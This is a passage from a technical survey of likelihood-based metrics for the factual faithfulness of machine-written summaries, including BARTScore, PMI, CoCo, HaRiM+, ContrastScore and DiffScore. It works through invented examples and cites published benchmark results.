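*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) found a similar pattern when a model answered questions from a given text. The model's top choice had an average probability of 0.41 when the answer was right and 0.25 when it was wrong, but the two groups overlapped substantially.

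### Three summaries of one article

An invented article shows how the inference can fail:

"Reykjavik city council voted on Tuesday to close the city's oldest swimming pool for 14 months while builders replace its leaking roof. The pool has about 600 visitors a day, and the council will run free buses to a pool nearby."

The three summaries below each have 30 words. The scores come from invented probabilities, with each word counted as one token.

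| Summary | Average log-probability | Does the article support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bathers at Reykjavik's oldest pool must swim elsewhere for over a year, with free transport laid on by the city council, until its roof no longer lets in the rain. | −1.61 | Yes |
| Reykjavik city council has voted to close the city's oldest swimming pool for 18 months while builders replace its leaking roof, and will run free buses to a pool nearby. | −0.48 | No, the closure is for 14 months |
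| The city council of Reykjavik, capital of Iceland, has voted to close its oldest swimming pool for 14 months while builders replace the leaking roof, and will run free buses. | −0.38 | No, the article doesn't mention Iceland |

The summary that the article fully supports has by far the lowest score. It uses "bathers" and "laid on" where BART would give the article's own words a higher probability. Its average probability of 0.2 per word gives a score of −1.61.

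The summary about the 18-month closure would have had an average log-probability of −0.30 with the correct number, 14. The model assigns "14" a probability of 0.8 and "18" a probability of 0.004, so the error lowers the sum of the log-probabilities by 5.3. Over 30 words, that lowers the average by only 0.18.

In the summary that mentions Iceland, "capital" is a little unexpected, at 0.05, but "of" and "Iceland" are then almost certain because the phrase appears in BART's training text. The added fact is true but would still fail a strict test of faithfulness. If the summary had instead added the pool's true opening date, which is probably not in the training text, the date would have been about as improbable as a made-up one. The score therefore depends partly on how well known a fact is.

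Scoring each summary by its least probable word would make the wrong number stand out more, but a rare synonym would stand out too. The later words of a false statement can also be easy to predict given the first, as "Iceland" is after "capital of". *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) tests whether false tokens are easier to detect at some positions in a false passage than at others, using signals such as the token's probability and the entropy of the model's prediction.

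### Rank19 and QAGS

The main evidence that BARTScore can test factual correctness comes from its original paper. On Rank19, Yuan and colleagues counted how often a metric scored the correct sentence in a pair higher. On QAGS, they calculated the Pearson correlation between a metric's scores and human judgments of correctness. One competing metric, FactCC, is a BERT model trained on artificial errors. The QAGS metric, which shares its name with the test set, generates questions and checks whether the summary and the article lead to the same answers.

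| Metric | Rank19, % correct | QAGS-CNN | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 63.0 | 0.459 | 0.097 |
| BERTScore | 71.3 | 0.576 | 0.024 |
| FactCC | 70.0 | – | – |
| QAGS | 72.1 | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| BARTScore, plain BART | 68.4 | 0.661 | 0.009 |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned on news summaries | 83.6 | 0.735 | 0.184 |
| Humans | 83.9 | – | – |

On Rank19, the fine-tuned scorer was about one pair out of 373 behind the human result. Both sentences in a pair have the same source, which removes some of the variation unrelated to correctness. QAGS summaries come from different articles, so that variation remains. Even so, the correlation with human judgments accounts for 54 per cent of their variation on QAGS-CNN, compared with 3 per cent on QAGS-XSUM.

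The scorer was fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, the collection that QAGS-CNN uses, but familiarity with that material does not seem to explain the drop. Plain BART, without that training, fell even further, from 0.661 to 0.009.

Rewording is a better explanation. An XSUM summary condenses an article of about 430 words into one sentence of about 23. Few of its phrases come straight from the article, so correct statements, like those in the reworded Reykjavik summary, can be as improbable as false ones. ROUGE-2 and BERTScore also did far worse on XSUM. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, examined metrics based on entailment, question answering and ChatGPT. For every metric that needed a cut-off between factual and non-factual summaries, the best cut-off was lower on XSUM than on CNN/DailyMail. They explain that even factual XSUM summaries tend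 to get low scores because their wording differs so much from the article's.

The errors differ too. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that the simple artificial errors commonly used to train detectors don't resemble the errors in XSUM summaries. The summarisers also differ between the two halves of QAGS, since an older system wrote the CNN summaries and BART, fine-tuned on XSUM, wrote the others. A BART scorer may assign high probability to nearly all of BART's summaries, whether or not they are correct.

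The human judgments for XSUM are also less reliable. The annotators' kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.34 for XSUM and 0.51 for CNN/DailyMail. Noisy judgments make a high correlation harder to reach, but they can't be the whole explanation, because another method did well on the same summaries.

### Copied sentences and copied articles

Extractive summaries consist of sentences copied from the article, while abstractive ones use new wording. Yuan and colleagues ranked the 24 summarisers in REALSumm by BARTScore and by human judgment, and found that BARTScore was worse at distinguishing among the ten extractive systems than among the 14 abstractive ones. They expect this weakness to matter less as abstractive systems replace extractive ones.

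REALSumm's raters judged how much of the reference each summary covered, so that comparison doesn't test faithfulness. For faithfulness, the greater danger is that BARTScore may rank copied text too far above reworded text. He and colleagues tested the extreme case by submitting the whole article as its own summary. The scores below come from the version of BART fine-tuned on news summaries.

| Text BART reads → text scored | Human summary | Copy of the article |
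|---|---|---|
| Article → candidate | −1.38 | −0.37 |
| Reference → candidate | −2.72 | −3.02 |
| Candidate → reference | −3.25 | −2.83 |
| Average of the last two | −2.98 | −2.93 |
| Article → candidate, summed instead of averaged | −82.95 | −166.25 |

A copy of the article is perfectly faithful, so the higher score in the first row is correct as a measure of faithfulness alone but misleading as a measure of summary quality. The score for the reference given the candidate also rises, since the article contains nearly everything a good summary would mention. Only the score for the candidate given the reference falls, because most of the article isn't in the reference.

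He et al. attribute this to averaging the log-probabilities. Summing them instead puts the human summary ahead, but brings back the bias towards short texts. They suggest checking separately whether a candidate has a reasonable length and whether it is too similar to the source.

### Cutting the summary short

In another test, He and colleagues removed more and more tokens from the end of each summary. BARTScore passed when it scored the reference given the candidate, because a truncated candidate contains less of the reference's information. It failed when it scored the candidate given the article or the reference, and when it averaged the scores of the candidate and the reference, each given the other.

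He and colleagues suspect that summaries of the same article are more alike at the beginning than at the end. Removing the end would then leave the part that is easiest to predict from a reference, which would raise the average. The beginning may also be easier to predict from the article, since news articles usually put the main facts first. All the metrics passed this test on single-sentence translations, where candidate and reference were nearly identical and missing words were easy to detect.

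As with the copied article, this is only partly a failure of faithfulness. "She went to" is a bad sentence, but it makes no false claim, and removing a sentence from a summary usually leaves fewer statements that could be unsupported. A faithfulness score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of coverage. He et al. recommend reporting the score for the reference given the candidate along with the other scores. That score can't replace the others, because the version trained on paraphrases didn't reliably fall when they put a summary's sentences in the wrong order.

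### Measuring copying instead of faithfulness

A metric can agree with human ratings by tracking something that is only correlated with faithfulness in the test set. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue test set containing only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would do very well on it without measuring response quality.

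On the SummEval summaries, FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human faithfulness ratings but 0.59 with density, which measures the length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. For DAE, another trained metric, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did.

This matters most when comparing good systems. Durmus and colleagues measured how often each metric ranked two summarisers correctly, first for all pairs of systems and then only for those that copied little and had human faithfulness ratings above 4.5 out of 5.

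| Metric | All pairs, % correct | Faithful systems that copy little, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3 | 59.2 |

Among the better systems, the first three metrics did worse than guessing. For the last row, Durmus and colleagues trained a new metric to recognise unfaithful summaries while penalising any internal representation from which density could be predicted. This metric did better on both comparisons, though 59 per cent is still not far above chance.

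They found a similar problem in dialogue, where they used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of responses. On one test set, perplexity alone agreed with human quality ratings about as well as the best trained metric. On another, a metric called MAUDE correlated more strongly with perplexity (0.373) than with human ratings (0.303). Perplexity doesn't depend on the preceding conversation, so it can't show whether a response is relevant.

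Durmus and colleagues didn't test BARTScore, but it also favours copied text. Density could therefore explain much of BARTScore's correlation with SummEval's consistency ratings, which is between 0.31 and 0.40 depending on the version.

### Methods built to check facts

Purpose-built methods are designed to measure whether the source supports the text. An entailment model estimates the probability that a source implies a statement. Its training examples include statements that use the source's words but contradict it, so copying words alone isn't enough for a high score. SummaC applies such a model to every pair of article and summary sentences, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence, and combines these scores.

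A question-answering method picks a phrase in the candidate, such as "18 months", and generates a question that the phrase answers, such as "How long will the pool be closed?" It then answers the question from the source and compares the two answers. In the Reykjavik example, the answer from the source is "14 months", so the method catches the error no matter how predictable the other 29 words are.

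AlignScore extends the entailment approach. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it as using a RoBERTa model trained on data from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and fact verification. The metric splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each sentence of the candidate against the chunk that best supports it, and averages these scores.

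*TRUE* (2022) compared these approaches with BARTScore on 11 collections of text that people had marked as consistent or inconsistent with a source. The scores below are the area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing gives 50. The average covers only nine collections because one of the metrics was trained on data from the other two.

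| Collection | Word overlap | BARTScore | Entailment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN | 63.8 | 80.9 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| QAGS-XSUM | 51.1 | 53.8 | 83.8 | 70.9 |
| SummEval | 61.4 | 73.5 | 80.5 | 78.8 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 86.4 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 79.7 |
| DialFact (dialogue) | 72.3 | 65.6 | 77.7 | 86.1 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 51.1 | 77.5 | 86.4 | 89.7 |
| Average of nine | 63.8 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 80.7 |

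BARTScore nearly matches the purpose-built methods on QAGS-CNN but performs close to chance on QAGS-XSUM, where the entailment model reaches 83.8. So the XSUM judgments contain a clear pattern that BARTScore misses. BARTScore does well on BEGIN, but so does simply counting the words that a text shares with its source.

BARTScore's result on PAWS is evidence that it measures more than shared words. Many of the false paraphrases in PAWS rearrange the original words, for example by swapping a record's producer and drummer. Word overlap can't distinguish these from true paraphrases, yet BARTScore reaches 77.5. It predicts each word from the source and the preceding words, so a name in the wrong role can be improbable even though the source contains it.

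The comparison probably understates what BARTScore can do. *TRUE* used the version trained on paraphrases, which did worse than the news-summary version on all three of Yuan and colleagues' factual tests. The entailment model also had 11 billion parameters, while BART-large has about 400 million. A smaller entailment model averaged 76.8, so about half the gap between the two methods may come from size.

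The purpose-built methods can also miss a small error in an otherwise correct text. In one example from *TRUE*, the source says that police questioned a French politician and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, but the generated text says the claims were that she "worked illegally". Most of the questions generated from that sentence have the same answer in both texts, so the question-answering method gives it a high score. *TRUE* suggests using the lowest score for any part of a text instead of the average, although this would reject more correct texts.

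### Newer summarisers make harder errors

High scores on these collections partly reflect the age of the summaries. Tang and colleagues combined nine collections into a benchmark, AggreFact, and grouped the summaries by the kind of model that wrote them. On CNN/DailyMail, the metrics' balanced accuracy was on average about ten points lower for fine-tuned models such as BART and T5 than for the oldest systems. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so random guessing scores 50. QAFactEval, a question-answering metric, fell from 80.3 to 61.6. Older systems often made obvious mistakes, such as repetition, which are easier to detect.

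AggreFact's original comparison doesn't include BARTScore or AlignScore. *FIZZ* (2024) reports that AlignScore scored 62.5 on CNN/DailyMail and 69.6 on XSUM for summaries by the newest group of models. QuestEval, a question-answering metric, scored higher on CNN/DailyMail (70.2) and lower on XSUM (59.5).

Purpose-built metrics also depend on surface features. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small classifier to predict factuality from features such as word overlap, then tested six metrics on the summaries it classified correctly and on those it misclassified. Every metric did worse on the misclassified summaries. They also added a random sentence from the source to summaries containing errors. This left the errors in place, but it raised most metrics' scores disproportionately, often by as much as correcting the errors did.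 A likelihood scorer that averages over tokens should have the same weakness, because the copied sentence is easy to predict.

The most robust of the six was a prompt asking GPT-4o-mini to rate consistency, but what the model had learned in training influenced its ratings. When the source was an ordinary Wikipedia text, the model rated an unsupported claim above a supported one in 0.2 per cent of cases. When Ramprasad and Wallace used sources altered to contain false information, it rated the unsupported but true claim higher in 3.1 per cent of cases. Similarly, in the Iceland example, BART's training makes a true statement probable although it is missing from the source.

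*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on AggreFact and three collections of text written by large language models. FaithBench, the hardest, contains summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
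|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

AlignScore, which does reasonably well on AggreFact's older summaries, is no better than guessing on FaithBench. Splitting the summaries into separate claims raises its FaithBench score to 62.8, presumably because a small error is no longer scored together with several correct statements. FaithBench exaggerates the difficulty, since its creators chose articles on which existing detectors disagreed. o3-mini reached 84.0 when its prompt included human annotations of nine other summaries of the same article, but this requires annotations for every article.

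Word overlap can still help detect errors that introduce new words. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied short hotel highlights that a language model wrote from longer descriptions. The share of a highlight's words that also appeared in the description had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with human judgments of whether the highlight contained errors. An older entailment model reached only 0.08, and a newer one 0.67. One highlight, used to check that raters were paying attention, mentioned views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Words such as "Hudson" are missing from the description, so both word overlap and likelihood should detect this error easily. Both would be less reliable if a highlight only added "not" to a sentence from the description.

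The choice of metric also depends on how researchers measure agreement with people. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), a language model acting as judge correlated best with human faithfulness ratings, but AlignScore and MiniCheck had better win rates. SummaC did poorly on both measures.

By 2026, it had also become harder to decide what to count as an error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models. Human raters considered the human summaries more faithful. Four automatic methods that checked each claim against outside sources also gave them higher scores, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13. But on a set of science news summaries, the human ones scored below the models' average when claims were checked only against the article. Their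 writers more often added true background information, which this kind of check counts as an error.

The human summaries also used a more varied vocabulary and followed the order of the source less closely than the models' summaries did. Liu and colleagues didn't test a likelihood scorer, but unusual wording and outside facts lowered or distorted the scores in the Reykjavik example. A scorer like BARTScore could therefore easily rate the models' summaries above the more faithful human ones.

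## Separating fluency from faithfulness in one score

When a candidate has a low likelihood given its source, the score doesn't show whether the grammar or the facts are to blame. Scoring the candidate twice, with the source and without it, gives a way to find out. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), so by definition

log p(candidate | source) = log p(candidate) + PMI

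The term log p(candidate) measures how ordinary the text is, whatever the source. PMI measures how much more probable the source makes it.

In the earlier BARTScore example, the source was "Engineers found cracks in the old bridge on Monday, and the council closed it for repairs." A grammatical error and a factual error lowered the score of "The bridge is closed" by the same amount. With some more invented probabilities for the case without a source, the two errors come apart:

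| Candidate | log p(candidate) | PMI | log p(candidate given source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed | −15.4 | +12.9 | −2.5 |
| The bridge are closed | −20.0 | +12.9 | −7.1 |
| The bridge is open | −15.0 | +7.9 | −7.1 |
| The singer is famous | −16.1 | −0.7 | −16.8 |

"Are" is a hundred times less probable than "is" both with and without the source, so the grammatical error cancels out of the PMI. The true and false sentences are equally probable without the source, but the source raises the probability of the false one less, so its PMI is lower.

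However, the false sentence has a PMI of +7.9, far above that of the irrelevant one. The source makes the word "bridge" 800 times more probable, which adds 6.7, while "open" lowers the PMI by only 1.3. A candidate can therefore get a high PMI by being about the right subject, even if it is false. PMI measures relevance more than faithfulness, unless the candidates match the source's topic equally well.

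PMI does fix one problem with plain likelihood. In the summary that called Reykjavik the "capital of Iceland", the unsupported word "Iceland" is as easy to predict without the article as with it, so its PMI is close to zero.

### What happens when PMI is the whole score

Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, tested PMI on pairs of summaries of the same article, one consistent with it and one not. They divided PMI by length and counted how often each of 23 language models gave the consistent summary the higher score. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, did so for 72.4 per cent of the pairs from XSUM, whose summaries mostly reword the article. PMI generally separated the two summaries better than log-likelihood.

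The result was very different for CNN/DailyMail, where the inconsistent summaries consisted of sentences copied from the article. Copied sentences can mislead when they lose their context, for example if "he" no longer refers to the right person. BLOOM scored the consistent summary higher in only 9.6 per cent of these pairs. Plain log-likelihood also favoured copied text, but less strongly.

PMI equals log p(candidate | source) − log p(candidate). The first term can't exceed zero, so PMI can't exceed −log p(candidate). Copied text comes close to this limit because it is almost certain given the source. The limit is higher for unusual text, so among copied summaries, a higher PMI mostly reflects rarer words and names.

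Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, allow a more direct comparison because they calculated several scores with the same model, LLaMA 7B. One is PMI per token, with each token weighted between 1 and 2.7. Another compares the summary's probability given the article with its probability when a copy of the summary also precedes the article. The copy should make every token nearly certain, so this second score is probably close to the ordinary likelihood given the article. Their metric, FFLM, combines these two scores with a third, which measures how much the summary raises the probability of the article. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings of faithfulness.

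| Score | QAGS-CNN | SummEval | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted PMI | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Comparison with a copy | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| FFLM | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

On the two CNN/DailyMail sets, subtracting log p(candidate) removed most of the useful signal. On QAGS-XSUM, PMI did slightly better than the comparison with a copy, and the combination did better than either. When Jia and colleagues sorted the errors by type, the scores that subtract a source-free probability were relatively good at detecting information that wasn't in the article, which fits the Iceland example. The comparison with a copy was better at detecting wrong names, wrong verbs and confused references.

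In dialogue, a reply depends on the conversation as well as on any document it draws from. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (2023) therefore keeps the conversation in both terms and removes only the document:

PMI-Faith = log p(reply | document, conversation) − log p(reply | conversation)

A reply gets no credit here for words that the conversation alone makes likely. It can still get credit for mentioning the document's subject.

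### Hiding the relevant sentences

CoCo, short for "counterfactual consistency", is a more selective version of the same idea. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, wanted to know how much a summary depends on its article and how much on habits of language that the summariser learned in training. They could have compared the article with an empty input, but a summarisation model has never seen an empty article, and theirs then gave almost every token a probability near zero. So they hid only the parts of the article related to the summary's key words:

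CoCo = (1/|Y′|) × Σ [p(yₜ | earlier tokens, X) − p(yₜ | earlier tokens, X′)]

Here X is the article, X′ is the article with those parts hidden, and Y′ is the set of key words in the summary, chosen by part of speech. The summary's other words remain as context, but the score excludes their probabilities.

In the Reykjavik example, the article says that a pool will close for 14 months. BART might give "14" a probability of 0.8 with the full article and 0.01 with that sentence hidden, for a contribution of 0.79. The false "18" might get 0.004 and 0.01, for a contribution of about zero. "Iceland" also contributes about zero, because hiding the sentence hardly changes its probability. In a real example from Xie and colleagues, the article says that Tiger Woods practised at Augusta on Monday, and the summary calls him "the American". "Monday" gets 0.63 and "Augusta" 0.41, but "American", which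 is true but not in the article, gets only 0.03.

How much to hide makes a difference. These are the Pearson correlations with human judgments of consistency:

| Hidden part of the article | QAGS-CNN | QAGS-XSUM | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.558 | 0.190 | 0.427 |
| Five-word spans | 0.573 | 0.187 | 0.436 |
| Whole sentences | 0.588 | 0.241 | 0.420 |
| The entire article | 0.553 | 0.196 | 0.412 |
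| Best competing metric | 0.492 | 0.200 | 0.380 |

Hiding the entire article comes closest to PMI, but hiding sentences did better on all three sets. If only single words are hidden, the model can often guess them from the rest of the sentence.

CoCo beat every metric in that comparison, which didn't include BARTScore. Yuan and colleagues' best version of BARTScore reached 0.735 on QAGS-CNN, well above CoCo. On QAGS-XSUM, CoCo scored higher, at 0.241 to BARTScore's 0.184, but Xie and colleagues used a scorer fine-tuned on XSUM there, so the difference may be due to the fine-tuning rather than the subtraction.

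CoCo also still favours copying. *The Exploration of Knowledge-Preserving Prompts for Document Summarisation* (2023) reports that CoCo scored machine summaries higher than human references because the machine summaries reused more of the article's exact words.

### A penalty for ignoring the source

HaRiM+ keeps the ordinary likelihood and adds a penalty for what its authors call hallucination risk. Son, Park and colleagues (2022), in *HaRiM+*, took the penalty from a method for training translation models, which can rely too heavily on the words they have already written and neglect the source. For each token, let p be its probability given the article and earlier tokens, and q its probability given the earlier tokens alone. Then

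HaRiM = average of (1 − p) × (1 − (p − q))

HaRiM+ = average of log p − 7 × HaRiM

Son and colleagues get q by giving the summarisation model an empty article, which Xie and colleagues had avoided. They found that this hardly matters, since the resulting penalties had a correlation of 0.997 with penalties that took q from a separately trained language model. But both versions of the penalty use the same p, which would raise the correlation even if their q values differed.

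The penalty is about 1.01 for the false "18", with p = 0.004 and q = 0.02, and about 0.04 for the correct "14". In a 30-word summary, the error now lowers the score by 0.40, compared with 0.18 under likelihood alone. The penalty works less well on other words. "Iceland" has a high p, so the factor (1 − p) removes nearly all of its penalty even though q is just as high. A correct but rare word such as "bathers", with p = 0.01 and q = 0.0001, gets a penalty of 0.98, almost as large as the wrong number's. When p is small, the penalty is close to 1 unless q is large, so HaRiM+ mostly penalizes improbable words a second time.

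HaRiM+ improved unevenly on BARTScore with the same model. On SummEval, the Kendall correlation with consistency ratings rose from 0.197 to 0.251, and with fluency ratings from 0.181 to 0.210. On QAGS-CNN, the correlation rose only from 0.470 to 0.478, and results barely changed on XSUM summaries or in translation. Averaged over SummEval's four qualities, the penalty alone reached 0.279 with this model, higher than the combined score, HaRiM+, at 0.265, although HaRiM+ was best with two other models.

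Son and colleagues also altered a human summary of a football report. Adding "not", so that a player was "not left on the bench", lowered its score by 0.19. A machine summary that raters had marked as entirely unfactual scored 0.70 below the original. Reversing a fact therefore lowered the score about a quarter as much as substituting a generally bad summary.

### Repairing the candidate before scoring it

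BARTScore++ separates major errors from minor ones rather than separating the candidate from its source. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis*, modelled it on how professional raters mark translations, deducting more for major errors than minor ones.

The program first repairs the candidate. It finds the token with the lowest probability given the reference, tries deleting it, replacing it or inserting another token, and keeps the version with the best BARTScore. It repeats this until the score stops improving or it reaches a fixed number of edits. With the reference "Mike goes to the bookstore", the candidate "Jerry goes to bookstore happily" becomes "Mike goes to bookstore" in two steps, and its score rises from −3.89 to −1.45. What the repairs gained counts as the cost of the explicit errors. The gap that remains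 between the repaired sentence and a perfect copy of the reference counts as the cost of the implicit errors, here the missing "the". If B(y) is the BARTScore of y given the reference r, and y* is the repaired candidate,

BARTScore++ = −w₁ × [B(y*) − B(y)] − w₂ × [B(r) − B(y*)]

where w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If both weights are 0.5, B(y*) cancels and the formula reduces to half of B(y) − B(r). Candidates with the same reference then rank exactly as they do under plain BARTScore, so any improvement in that ranking has to come from unequal weights. In one translation test, the best ratio of w₁ to w₂ varied from 1 to 1.7 depending on how many of the top systems Lu and colleagues included. They also recommend choosing the ratio separately for each task.

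The improvements are consistent but small. On Rank19, accuracy rose from 83.65 to 84.18 per cent, or two more pairs out of 373. The correlation rose from 0.735 to 0.740 on QAGS-CNN and from 0.184 to 0.193 on QAGS-XSUM. The average for sentences generated from data improved more, from 0.244 to 0.260. Scoring also became slower, taking 1.3 to 2.2 seconds per text on REALSumm, compared with 0.9 for BARTScore with its added phrases.

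The program uses BART's probabilities to choose what to repair, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to false judgments. The program leaves a false word unchanged if BART assigns it a high probability, and it may "repair" a correct synonym that has a low probability and count it as an explicit error.

### Subtracting a weaker model

ContrastScore also compares two probabilities for each token, but both come with the source or reference in view. They differ in the model that supplies them. Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025), in *ContrastScore*, use a large model, the "expert", and a small one from the same family, the "amateur":

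ContrastScore = Σ log |p_expert − γ × p_amateur|

They set γ to 0.1. The idea comes from contrastive decoding, which generates text by choosing words that a large "expert" model gives a much higher probability than a small "amateur" model does. The small model tends to give repetitive and obvious text a high probability, so subtracting its scores should leave what the larger model has learned better.

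Contrastive decoding uses the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which works badly for grading. If both models give a word the same probability, the ratio is 1 whether that probability is 0.9 or 0.1, so the score doesn't distinguish likely words from unlikely ones. With subtraction, the scores in these two cases are 0.81 and 0.09. The ratio also becomes enormous when the amateur's probability is close to zero. On SummEval, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.429 for the ratio of Llama 8B to Llama 3B, 0.457 for Llama 8B alone, and 0.498 for ContrastScore.

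The results for translation are averages over three language pairs. "Ensemble" means the average of the two models' probabilities.

| Scorer | Translation given the source | Translation given a reference | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B alone | 0.566 | 0.536 | 0.457 |
| Ensemble, 8B and 3B | 0.549 | 0.539 | 0.474 |
| ContrastScore, 8B and 3B | 0.572 | 0.560 | 0.498 |
| ContrastScore, 3B and 1B | 0.482 | 0.546 | 0.474 |

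ContrastScore's gain over Llama 8B was only 0.006 when the models scored translations against the source, and it did slightly worse on Hebrew to English (0.482 against 0.491). Wang and colleagues chose the value of γ that worked best on Chinese to English, one of the three test pairs, and that choice could easily account for so small a gain. When the models scored translations against references, the gain was 0.024. The pair of smaller models beat Llama 8B with references and on summaries, and ran about 1.5 times as fast, but did far worse than Llama 8B when scoring translations against the source.

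Ratings of individual qualities are more useful than averages for separating fluency from faithfulness, because subtracting a weaker model's score can improve a metric without making it a better test of facts. With Llama 8B and 3B, subtraction raised the correlation with coherence from 0.368 to 0.462 and with fluency from 0.539 to 0.575, but the correlation with consistency was almost unchanged (0.588 and 0.587). With the Qwen models, the correlation with consistency did rise, from 0.560 to 0.606.

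Because the formula takes an absolute value, the score can rise as the expert's probability falls. If the amateur's probability is exactly ten times the expert's, such as 0.5 against 0.05, the difference is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. If the amateur's probability stays at 0.5 and the expert's falls to 0.04, the absolute difference is 0.01. If the expert's falls further to 0.01, the absolute difference grows to 0.04.

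This happens in the paper's example, a Chinese question about where to find a product's anti-counterfeiting mark. Human raters preferred the translation with the word "logo", but the expert gave that word a probability of only 0.0005. The amateur gave it 0.066, so the formula produced a value of 0.006, about 13 times the expert's, and ranked that translation first. The ranking was right, but only because the amateur's higher probability raised the score, when the subtraction is meant to do the opposite.

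### Recovering hidden words

DiffScore replaces the left-to-right scorer with a masked diffusion language model, which restores hidden tokens. Lai and colleagues built it in 2026 on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind. They mainly argue that part of a left-to-right model's score depends on position, because early words have less context. LLaDA can use the words on both sides of a hidden token.

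The program picks a share between 0 and 1 and hides each token of the candidate with that probability. LLaDA reads the whole source and whatever is still visible of the candidate, and predicts the hidden tokens. The program averages the log-probabilities of the correct tokens, then repeats this with other shares and other random choices, 20 times by default, and averages the results:

DiffScore = (1/K) × Σₖ (1/|Mₖ|) × Σ log p(cᵢ | source, visible tokens)

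K is the number of repetitions, Mₖ is the set of tokens hidden in repetition k, and the inner sum runs over those tokens. With invented probabilities, three repetitions for "The bridge is closed" might look like this:

| Visible part of the candidate | Probabilities of the hidden tokens | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is ___ | closed 0.9 | −0.11 |
| The ___ is ___ | bridge 0.6, closed 0.7 | −0.43 |
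| ___ ___ ___ closed | The 0.4, bridge 0.4, is 0.5 | −0.84 |

The score is −0.46, the average of the last column. Hiding exactly one token at a time would give the pseudo-log-likelihood, in which "San" makes "Francisco" easy to predict and vice versa. When a larger share of tokens is hidden, both words are often hidden together, so the model can't use either one to predict the other.

The score has four versions. The first scores the candidate without the source and is meant to measure fluency. The second scores it with the source visible and is meant to measure faithfulness. The third measures coverage by hiding parts of the source while the candidate stays visible, and the fourth averages the second and third. The second score minus the first only approximates pointwise mutual information, because the default average is not a log-likelihood. With the weights that give the usual lower bound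 on the log-likelihood, the average correlation on SummEval was 0.371, compared with 0.410 for the default.

Lai and colleagues tested LLaDA as it was and after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail, the same collection that BARTScore uses. These are the average correlations for each task:

| Scorer | Summarisation | Translation | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.519 | 0.342 | 0.240 |
| DiffScore, not fine-tuned | 0.528 | 0.345 | 0.245 |
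| DiffScore, fine-tuned | 0.544 | 0.356 | 0.310 |

The fine-tuned version did better than BARTScore on all nine data-to-text measures, although it was fine-tuned only on news summaries. In summarisation it did better on ten of twelve measures, with the largest gain on SummEval's consistency ratings, from 0.384 to 0.486. It did worse on SummEval's coherence (0.386 against 0.441) and relevance ratings.

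Some of DiffScore's smaller wins depend on how well BARTScore did in this rerun. On Rank19, BARTScore got 79.6 per cent of the pairs right in the rerun, against DiffScore's 83.6, but Yuan and colleagues reported 83.6 per cent for BARTScore, the same as DiffScore. On QAGS-CNN, their figure of 0.735 for BARTScore is slightly above DiffScore's 0.730.

### Does the share of hidden words separate the qualities?

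Lai and colleagues also calculated the score for one share at a time. With few tokens hidden, the model has to get local grammar right, while with most of them hidden it has to rely on the overall subject and structure. They conclude that fluency shows at low shares and coherence at high ones. These are the Spearman correlations on SummEval for half of the shares they tried:

| Share hidden | Fluency | Consistency | Relevance | Coherence |
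|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.276 | 0.334 | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| 30% | 0.300 | 0.385 | 0.199 | 0.162 |
| 50% | 0.335 | 0.407 | 0.246 | 0.224 |
| 70% | 0.330 | 0.434 | 0.264 | 0.248 |
| 90% | 0.298 | 0.378 | 0.356 | 0.394 |

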